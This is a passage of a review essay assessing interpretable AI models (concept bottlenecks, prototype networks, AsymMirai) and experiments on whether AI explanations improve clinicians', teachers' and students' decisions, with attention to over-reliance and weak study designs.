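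Developers can easily miss leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate findings can leak, and that leakage doesn't lower a model's performance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the finding labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" model, which avoids hand annotation, leaked strongly. Avoiding the cost of annotation this way can therefore undermine the reason for having named findings.

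One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each finding, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues note that such a model can't leak if its two parts are also trained separately.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that banning leakage would make many models useless. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that must identify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it can get that information elsewhere. On this view, some leakage is harmless if the model is also trained to predict well when a person supplies the correct concepts. With an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

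This is a good defence of leaky models as tools that a doctor can correct, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis rests only on the listed findings. A patient disputing the diagnosis would need that to be true.

### Comparing a mammogram with stored examples

Some findings are easier to show than to name. A prototype network stores small pieces of training images and compares parts of each new image with them. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built one for breast masses that a radiologist has already located. It works in four steps:

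1. A network divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers.
2. The model measures the squared distance d between every cell and each of 11 prototypes, and converts it into a similarity of roughly log((d + 1) / d). A distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a distance of 4 gives 0.2.
3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of edge: smooth, indistinct or spiky.
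4. It multiplies the three edge scores by −16, −10 and +6 and adds them up. A higher total means a higher probability of cancer.

A radiologist can see which stored example the model matched to which part of the mass. Anyone who thinks an indistinct edge is a warning sign can see that the model treats it as evidence that the mass is benign, and ask why.

IAIA-BL, an interpretable model, classified the edges of masses about as well as an opaque network (AUC 0.951 against 0.947). In identifying cancer, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the opaque network and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. These tests used only 75 to 78 images, too few to show whether either model was better. The researchers also excluded masses with obscured edges, which made up just over half of their collection.

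The prototype design did not guarantee sensible reasons. In an earlier version without guidance from radiologists, only 51% of the most strongly matching area lay on the mass. Barnett and colleagues had a radiologist mark the relevant parts of 30 images and penalised matches elsewhere, which raised the figure to 94%. Even then, only 41% of the area fell on the parts of the edge the radiologist considered relevant. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), a successor, uses prototypes of several sizes to capture finer detail.

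These percentages show where the matches are, but not whether a person would find the matching patches alike. The network computes similarity from 512 unnamed numbers, so two patches might be close because of contrast or grain that a radiologist would ignore. Barnett and colleagues respond that experts can inspect the prototypes and delete any without medical meaning, but a medically meaningful prototype could still match the wrong patches. They left tests with radiologists using the system to future work.

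### AsymMirai and Mirai

Mirai is a deep network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) found that Mirai relies on differences between the two breasts. When they gave it mirrored images in place of a real left and right pair, it predicted a low risk even for women with lesions that needed follow-up.

They then built AsymMirai, which keeps the same kind of image-reading network as Mirai but replaces everything after it with a comparison of the left and right breasts. The risk score is the largest local difference, averaged over two views, and a red box marks its location. For cancer within one year, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 and Mirai's was 0.84. At five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. The one-year test included more than 16,000 women, so this is much firmer evidence of a performance gap than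 the IAIA-BL result.

The red box can help a doctor discount a false alarm. In one case, an implant was visible in only one of the two images, and in another the breast was badly positioned. But the box shows only where the breasts differ most. The model measures that difference as a distance between unnamed features, so the doctor still has to work out what the difference consists of.

AsymMirai isn't an explanation of Mirai. The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so they often rank the same women differently. The simpler design also didn't remove the disparity between racial groups. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, while Mirai's was 0.69 and 0.77.

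### Essays: readable features and separate traits

An essay scorer can use features that people have named, as Project Essay Grade did in the 1960s, or it can score separate traits and combine them. A neural network or language model can instead produce a mark directly from the text.

Named features make a model's calculation readable, but they can be poor reasons for a mark. Suppose a scoring model adds one point for every 100 words. It may predict teachers' marks quite well, because students with more to say tend to write more. But a student who pads a 300-word essay to 500 words gains two points over one who makes the same argument in 300. Because this shortcut is visible, teachers can object to it more easily than to a hidden one, but students can also exploit it more easily.

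Such features also miss meaning. An essay that correctly says a passage supports the mayor's plan can have the same length, vocabulary and sentence structure as one that wrongly says the passage opposes it.

Trait scores are closer to what a teacher would discuss. The Texas rubric, which marks Ideas and Conventions separately, resembles a bottleneck with two findings. If a statistical model produces the trait scores, a student learns which trait lost points but not why. Leakage is possible here too, since a model might give higher Ideas marks to essays with good spelling. A testing agency could check for this by correcting only the spelling in a batch of essays and seeing whether the Ideas marks rise.

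Hemenway and Wolfe's 61 readable features reproduced most of the variation in their transformers' scores, but this measures agreement with the transformers, not with people. The remaining variation might come from the transformers assessing content well, or it might be noise, so the result doesn't show which kind of scorer is more accurate. Sixty-one features are also a lot for a student to read.

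### When the gap is small

The knee models lost no accuracy because experts already grade arthritis from a short list of findings. The same design did lose accuracy on bird photographs. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of birds from 200 species. A bottleneck with 112 named attributes, such as wing colour, misidentified 19.9% when its two parts were trained together and 24.0% when they were trained separately. Much of the lost accuracy on the birds therefore came from training the parts separately, which limits leakage and had lost almost no accuracy on the knees.

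The gap is likely to be small when experts can name nearly everything relevant and a network can recognise it reliably. It grows when an image contains useful patterns that nobody has named, which may be why AsymMirai trails Mirai. Essays pose a different problem, because a rubric names what matters, but someone or something still has to judge "development of ideas" from the text.

The accuracy gap can also reverse when test images differ from training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models, which predict species from attributes, got 48% to 50% wrong. The bottleneck models did better because attributes such as wing colour occur in many species and so were less closely tied to any one background.

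## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

Koh and colleagues improved their model's arthritis grades by giving it radiologists' recorded readings, but no doctor used the model, so the study can't show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In experiments with clinicians, explanations sometimes improved decisions, more often made no clear difference, and occasionally made wrong advice more persuasive.

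### The right comparison

The effect of an explanation is the difference between how well clinicians decide when AI advice includes an explanation and how well they decide when the same advice does not. Comparing explained advice with no advice can't isolate this effect, because the prediction alone may help.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with a model's predictions, and finally with predictions and saliency maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with the maps added. The predictions alone account for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. The remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant, and amounts to about 7 of 875 readings if every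 neurosurgeon read every scan. Because the maps always came last, even that gain might come from a third look at the scan. When the explanations prompted neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues report that 23 of 34 studies found a positive effect on decisions. They include the neurosurgeon experiment among the 23 and give the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, so their count overstates what explanations add.

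Trust is a separate outcome, and more of it is not always better. A clinician who trusts a model more may accept more of both its right and wrong answers. Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses and is right about 80 of 100 patients. Clinicians accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Adding an explanation raises these figures to 95% and 60%.

| | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with explanation |
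|---|---|---|
| 80 patients with right advice | 72 | 76 |
| 20 patients with wrong advice | 12 | 8 |
| All 100 patients | 84 | 84 |

The doctors are exactly as accurate with the explanation as without it, but they catch only 8 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. If the same model is right about only 60 of 100 patients at another hospital, doctors there would make 78 correct decisions without the explanation and 73 with it.

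An experiment that uses only correct advice can't detect this kind of over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct.

### Mixed results across 13 studies

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

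In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging, though two of them also found that explanations improved performance overall. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy while making a model's errors harder to catch.

Explanations increased trust and related attitudes in four studies, decreased them in three and left them unchanged in three. Some of the decreases were desirable, because clinicians lost trust when they saw an explanation of wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when they should.

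A count of studies is only a rough guide. Jackson and colleagues used "explanation" for anything intended to clarify a model's advice, so the 13 studies tested quite different things. A study can also find no effect because it was too small to detect one.

### Explanations of a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that uses the wrong evidence. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive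 pulmonary disease.

In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI, but that gain includes the benefit of the prediction itself. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. Jackson and colleagues list the experiment among the six that found no effect of explanations on performance.

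The explanations gave clinicians a fair chance to notice the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The study's main weakness is that clinicians judged written cases instead of treating patients. On a ward, a clinician could examine the patient again or order another test, and might grow wary of a model after seeing it fail.

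Better-drawn heat maps may not reduce clinicians' over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced this over-reliance. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the faults of Grad-CAM and similar methods can't account for the result.

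### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that labels the features behind its diagnosis, whereas a heat map only marks a location. The model detects features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. If it finds at least two features of melanoma, it diagnoses melanoma, lists the features and outlines them on the image.

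The researchers asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician identifies correctly. It was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The 0.9-point gain after adding the explanation was not statistically significant. With the explanation added, 52 clinicians performed better, 34 performed worse and 30 performed the same.

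Yet the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%. Clinicians trusted the model just as much when its reported certainty was low as when it was high.

They also agreed with more of the model's wrong diagnoses, 67.9% compared with 63.0%. This difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 11. An 11-point increase would be serious for patients with melanoma, and the experiment doesn't rule it out. Every clinician also saw the explanations last, so the effect of the explanations is hard to separate from that of practice.

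A second experiment had a better result. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an improved version of the model with 76 dermatologists, whose eye movements were tracked. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with only the model's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same images again with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 percentage points, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device instead of a webcam, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

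The explanations again came second, so some of the gain may come from seeing each image twice. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, although the evidence they cite comes from radiology. The dermatologists might also have paid more attention in one phase than the other. Showing half of them the explanations first would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of the explanations.

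The researchers suggest three reasons why this experiment found a benefit when the first did not. The model was more accurate, the dermatologists didn't have to rate their confidence and trust for every image, and the screen showed only the model's most confident explanation. All three are plausible, but no one has tested them separately.

In the eye-tracking data, when dermatologists had explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points if they disagreed with the model and 16.7 if they agreed. The pattern was similar without explanations. Looking harder at disagreements is sensible, but over-reliance occurs when a doctor agrees with a wrong diagnosis, and the dermatologists gave less attention to cases where they agreed.

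### Three ways for a language model to answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which avoided the problem of order. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

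| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points.

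However, the two groups received different advice. The model diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. One extra correct case can raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points, so better advice may explain much of the difference between the groups. When Spitzer and colleagues limited the analysis to cases where the advice was equally correct in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases where AI advice made the most difference, and that radiologists shown the reasoning still did better when the full analysis adjusted for correctness.

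Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning helps radiologists spot its mistakes. Their data support this when the reasoning is compared with a ranked list of five diagnoses. They suggest that radiologists may see such a list as complete and stop considering other diagnoses. But radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only a single diagnosis, so the reasoning did not clearly protect them from errors.

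Relying too little on GPT-4 also lowered the radiologists' scores. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so on average they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

Most of these experiments concern diagnosis. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a treatment decision. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases of type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation listed the factors that contributed most to the recommendation, such as earlier doses and blood glucose readings.

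The clinicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10 when the clinicians saw the explanation. The order of the phases was fixed here too, although at least a week passed between them.

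For 10 cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the factors and their effects to produce explanations that made no medical sense, without warning the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some instances reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The study measured benefit by combining dose accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may reflect clinicians sensibly losing confidence when the explanations made no sense. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because the test included only eight clinicians and 10 cases.

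A less obvious weakness of the normal explanations is that they could hide the dosing model's errors from doctors. They came from a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of factors, and the researchers constrained it to agree with medical knowledge. For example, they discouraged explanations in which a rise in blood glucose lowered the recommended dose. With these constraints, experts judged 74.3% of the listed items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing model, so if the model wrongly lowered the dose as glucose rose, the explanation could still look correct.

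### Why some explanations may work better

Explanations in clinical terms seem more promising than heat maps, though the evidence is thin. Ud Din and colleagues compare three small studies of prostate MRI. In one, 10 radiologists found attribution heat maps hard to interpret and of no clinical use. In a companion study, such maps did not help 10 radiologists find lesions. In the third, explanations based on clinical concepts helped seven radiologists score scans more accurately. The studies differed in design, so the type of explanation may not fully explain the different results. The two melanoma experiments also tested explanations in clinical terms, and only one found a significant gain in accuracy.

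Ud Din and colleagues also favour explanations that use examples, such as similar past cases. In one study of 16 clinicians, such explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The strongest study they cite for this approach had 118 participants and found that counterfactual images increased trust and satisfaction more than heat maps did. But those participants weren't experts, so the study provides little evidence about clinicians' decisions.

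More detail can also lead to worse decisions. When 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer images, adding tumour locations and confidence values to the model's advice lowered their accuracy.

The effect of expertise varies between studies. In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians with the most experience of examining skin lesions under magnification gained most from explanations, while those who rarely did such examinations lost most. In the insulin study, junior clinicians gained most. The second melanoma experiment found no relation between years of experience and the effect of explanations.

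The benefit may depend on whether a clinician can check the explanation against the patient, which would account for these results. A junior doctor can look up yesterday's glucose reading in the record, but judging whether a lesion contains grey patterns takes training. In one study that Jackson and colleagues report, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not other clinicians, which fits this idea. No experiment discussed here tested the idea directly.

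To check an explanation, a doctor has to judge whether the finding it cites is present and whether it supports the diagnosis. If a model cites fluid at the base of the left lung as evidence of heart failure, the doctor can look for the fluid on the scan and consider what else might have caused it. If the model cites low bone density in an 85-year-old as evidence of pneumonia, the finding may be real but doesn't support the diagnosis. A heat map over the ribs makes relevance hard to judge because it doesn't name the finding. An explanation may also give a good reason for the diagnosis that the model didn't actually use.

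### What clinicians ask for

Many clinicians are less interested in how a model works than research on explanations might suggest. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Most had no strong wish to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was highly accurate. Several said that emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output, and one emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less."

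That condition about accuracy matters because most of these clinicians distrusted the software they already had, and some had learned in training to ignore its readings. They did like displays that highlighted the relevant part of the recording, and a few wanted explanations to learn a model's weaknesses or reassure patients. The clinicians were volunteers talking mainly about future systems, so they might want more explanation from a real system that contradicted them.

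*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use a model's output and act on it in their normal work, while the AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. A clinician might therefore get more from a statement such as "not tested on patients under 18; repeat the scan if the result is uncertain" than from a list of SHAP values.

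Asking clinicians which explanation they prefer doesn't show which one will help them. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), 10 Italian hospital doctors saw predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed admission, with three types of explanation for each patient. The doctors preferred SHAP, mainly for its simplicity. In 100 assessments, they agreed with the prediction 86 times, although half the predictions were wrong and they knew that some would be. They must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions.

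Bergomi and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so they can't show that the explanations caused this. They also showed each doctor five correct predictions before five wrong ones, which may have built trust. They counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision.

Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. This happened often in a study of 27 ophthalmologists, which Ud Din and colleagues rate at low risk of bias.

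### How little evidence comes from real care

Only 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies, of which 4 took place in real clinical settings and 33 involved no more than 10 clinicians.

In one of those four studies, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 during routine work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another of the studies, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured whether explanations improved patients' health, and none that followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust a model.

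## Do explanations help teachers and students?

An explanation in education has to help a teacher decide what to teach next or a student decide what to change, and a list of influential features does neither. Suppose a model predicts that a student will fail an online course, and SHAP ranks low viewing time as the main reason. The student may have skipped the videos or may already know the material, and neither teacher nor student can tell from the list whether more watching would help. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) draws on research on learning for three questions that feedback should answer, "Where am I going?", "How am I doing?" and "Where to next?", and the SHAP list answers only part of the second.

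### Choosing the next task

BKT gives a teacher an estimate of mastery for each skill, while DKT gives only predicted chances of success. Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen tested whether this difference matters for teaching in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* They also included performance factors analysis (PFA), an interpretable model that starts from a baseline ability and adds one fixed amount for each past success and another for each past failure.

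The students were simulated using a version of the Elo rating system from chess. Each had two skills to learn and four possible tasks. Tasks 1 and 2 trained one skill each, while tasks 3 and 4 trained both. Students learned twice as much from succeeding at a task as from failing it, and more from a hard task than from an easy one with the same result. Task 4 was the best choice because it trained both skills and was harder than task 3.

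In the first study, a program chose the tasks and decided when to stop, using each model in turn. In the second, 12 teachers made these decisions.

| Model | Tasks to mastery, program | Stopped before mastery, program | Tasks to mastery, teachers | Stopped before mastery, teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 6 | 0% | 8 | 16% |
| PFA | 6 | 0% | 7 | 5% |
| DKT | 14 | 24% | 7 | 3% |

The program did much worse with DKT. In most DKT runs it did not stop on its own, and the researchers had to cut it off at 30 tasks. But no person read any model's output in this study, so it shows only that an explicit estimate of ability is useful to a program. For DKT, the researchers had to improvise that estimate from how its predictions would change after a right or wrong answer. They also trained DKT on only 500 simulated students, which is little data for a neural network.

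The models also differed in accuracy, with PFA predicting 81% of answers correctly, DKT 72% and BKT 70%. PFA had an advantage because it uses the same kind of formula as the simulated students and the researchers had added task difficulty to it. Its good result may therefore be due more to accuracy than to interpretability. BKT is a fairer comparison with DKT, because it was slightly less accurate, yet simulated students using it reached mastery in less than half as many tasks.

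That advantage disappeared when teachers were in charge. Each teacher taught nine simulated students, three per model, without knowing which model was in use. The screen always showed past answers and the predicted chance of success on each task, and for BKT and PFA it also showed a graph of estimated ability. Teachers rated the versions with graphs as more usable (about 60 out of 100, against 50 for DKT) and trusted them more, but the simulated students they taught with those versions didn't learn any faster.

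Khalid and colleagues report that students reached mastery significantly faster with DKT than with BKT (p ≈ 0.047), but they used a one-sided test and the difference went against their hypothesis. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, so it is safer to conclude that there was no clear difference. With BKT, teachers stopped too soon in roughly six of 36 runs, compared with one for DKT, perhaps because they believed BKT's graph, which tended to overstate mastery.

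Teachers also picked task 4 much more often when they had no graph. Perhaps people who see one skill lagging on a graph are tempted to practise that skill alone. The researchers suggest that teachers may have misread the graphs or had too much to take in, but their data don't show which. Teachers using DKT needed half as many tasks as the program did with the same model, so they must have relied on something besides its predictions, possibly the information on the screen about which tasks trained which skills.

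This may not fully carry over to a classroom. The 12 teachers worked at one university institute, and some may have had as little as six months' experience. The researchers also invented the subject, space travel for camels, so that knowledge of a real subject wouldn't affect the comparison. This removed what may be the best use of a readable estimate, which is that teachers can check it against what they already know. For example, a maths teacher who sees "fractions: 90%" beside the name of a child who can't halve a recipe can overrule the model.

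A readable estimate of ability may also be poor. Khalid and colleagues cite work by Scruggs and co-workers on a learning game, in which a very simple baseline tended to predict later test scores better than most models' estimates did.

### Which explanation do educators believe?

LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same student, and a teacher who sees both has to choose which to trust. For *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 university educators in technical subjects about models that predict who will pass a course. The first five interviews were pilots, so the results come from the other 21 educators, whom the researchers recruited largely through their own networks.

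Each educator compared explanations for two courses. For each course, they saw three unlabelled charts and said which they trusted most. One chart came from LIME, one came from SHAP, and one was a decoy in which the researchers had switched some signs of passing into signs of failing.

| Course | SHAP | LIME | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
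| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Educators chose the decoy, an explanation that was wrong by design, 12 times out of 42, compared with about 14 expected by chance. They strongly favoured LIME for one course and SHAP for another, and only three of the 21 chose the same method for both. Their choices therefore weren't random, but their preferences gave them almost no protection against the decoy.

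Swamy and colleagues think that educators trusted whichever chart matched their existing beliefs, but the evidence for this is modest. Before seeing the charts, the educators named the features they expected to matter, and these matched their chosen explanation in only about 26% of cases.

Even so, 18 of the 21 educators came up with at least one idea for improving a course after the researchers showed them which features differed most between the two courses. Common suggestions were to spread quizzes more evenly or shorten the videos. Nobody tested the ideas, and there was no comparison group, so the educators might have thought of shorter videos anyway. The educators also struggled because the charts did not show causation.

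Explanations may be easier to use when they draw on knowledge of the school subject. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 41 practising chemistry teachers saw recommendations with different kinds of explanation. The teachers understood explanations based on subject knowledge better than those based on data. The better they understood an explanation, the more they tended to trust the system and accept its recommendation. Their views on teaching and the prospect of a lighter workload also affected whether they would adopt the system.

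This resembles the clinical findings, where explanations in a dermatologist's terms looked more promising than heat maps. But a correlation between understanding and trust doesn't show that one causes the other. In earlier interviews, Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron found that school teachers interpreted explanations subjectively, so two teachers may take different advice from the same chart.

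### Feedback that students prefer

*iLLuMinaTE* uses a language model to turn the output of LIME or a counterfactual method into a short message for a student. Its instructions to the model draw on theories of how people explain things to one another. One version has the model prioritize causes that are recent, unusual and within the student's control. Such a message comes much closer to answering "Where to next?" than a ranking of 45 features does.

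In an experiment with 114 university students, 89.5% of choices favoured these messages over the original charts and text. Each choice offered three versions of the new message and only one of the old, so a student choosing at random would have favoured the new messages 75% of the time. Students still chose the new messages more often than chance would predict, and they also rated them as more useful (4.18 out of 5 for one version, compared with 3.59).

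The reported gains in performance are less convincing because they are only predicted. Students picked an action for the following week, such as studying more regularly. The researchers then raised the matching features in simulated students' records and reran a prediction model. Predicted performance rose by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method, but nobody actually studied more regularly.

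The messages were about equally readable whichever method supplied the scores, so a student could not tell from them that another method might have given different advice. Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, includes this experiment and the educator interviews, along with studies of 56 teachers and 20 learning scientists. All four examined what people thought of explanations or would do with them, and none measured learning.

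### Did students learn more?

Clinical researchers have run more experiments on explanations than education researchers, usually with larger groups of professionals, and have more often tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Education's one advantage is that several school experiments have measured test scores, although most are small or loosely controlled. The review of medical imaging found no study that measured patients' health.

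The most encouraging study took place in a Japanese high school. In *Beyond recommendation acceptance*, Dai, Takami and colleagues (2024) gave seven classes software that recommended maths problems for a holiday assignment. Students in three of the classes also saw explanations showing their estimated mastery of each concept and how much a problem should improve it. The explanations came from the calculation that chose the problems, rather than from a separate guess at how it worked.

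Between a midterm and a test after the holiday, the scores of students who received explanations rose by 0.13 standard deviations relative to their peers, while the scores of those who didn't fell by 0.13. The gap is enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, so extra practice doesn't explain the gap. Dai and colleagues suggest that students benefited from seeing what they did and didn't know.

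The result is fragile, though. Its p-value of 0.048 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.10 in a two-sided one. The researchers assigned whole classes to each version but analysed the students as if they were independent, so one unusually good class could account for much of the gap. The two tests the students took also covered different topics. The analysis left out students who missed a test or never opened the recommendations, which removed 49% of the group without explanations and 35% of the group with them.

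*Construction of an English Grammar Quiz Recommendation System* (Takii, Tanimura and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, in which software recommended grammar exercises to 349 students over a winter holiday. Some classes also saw explanations, for instance that an exercise covered a rule they needed for another they had got wrong. Test scores didn't differ significantly between the groups, but this is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because only about 10% of students used the recommendations and the test had just five questions. Takii and colleagues conclude that explanations improved trust and motivation, but no difference in their survey came close to statistical significance.

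In Takami, Flanagan and colleagues' *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model-Based Explainable Recommender* (2024), 115 middle school students used recommendations that were based on Bayesian knowledge tracing and came with explanations. Students who clicked on more of the recommendations improved more (a correlation of 0.30), but this may be because keen students both click more and improve more.

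Many students ignore explanations unless the software prompts them to look. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) compared 24 students who had opened explanations of a tutoring program's hints with 17 who received hints alone. It excluded six students who could have opened an explanation but never did, so the explanation group may have been keener to begin with. Less conscientious students learned more with explanations than without, while more conscientious students learned less.

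*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) followed this up with students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of hard thinking. For one group, the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a prompt to reconsider appeared if they closed it too soon. These students looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 for students who had to click a button, and they learned more. The final groups had only 20 and 16 students. Both groups had access to explanations, so the experiment tested a way of getting students to read them. Reading alone wasn't enough, since the two students who spent longest on the later pages of the explanations, both in the group that had to click, learned very little.

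*iLLuMinaTE* cites a study by Hur and co-workers in which feedback based on explanation methods took a lot of work to integrate and produced limited learning gains compared with expert feedback.

### Telling students how good the grader is

None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helped a student contest a mark. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) came closest. In it, 155 programming students described in plain English what pieces of code did, and GPT-4 graded their answers. All received the same kind of written feedback. A randomly chosen half were also told how the grader worked, how accurate it had been on each question, and to try rewording any answer it marked wrong.

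Informing the students made sense because Hsu and co-workers, whom Orgill and colleagues cite, had found that students wrote worse answers when they believed such graders only looked for keywords. The informed students rated the grader's accuracy higher than the others did, at 0.90 compared with 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2. They may partly have been repeating what they had just read, that the grader was about as accurate as a person. They were no more willing to let it grade a real test. Scores on a five-question test didn't differ either, but the activity was short and the researchers had included the test mainly to check that the groups were comparable.

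Orgill and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Li and co-workers deliberately made a grader err. Marking wrong answers as right harmed learning, because students rarely suspected a mistake in their favour. A student who gets an undeserved zero has more reason to question the mark. A student who knows that a grader is 85% accurate can expect about 15 wrong marks in 100, but can't tell which ones are wrong.

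## Can testing and monitoring stand in for explanation?

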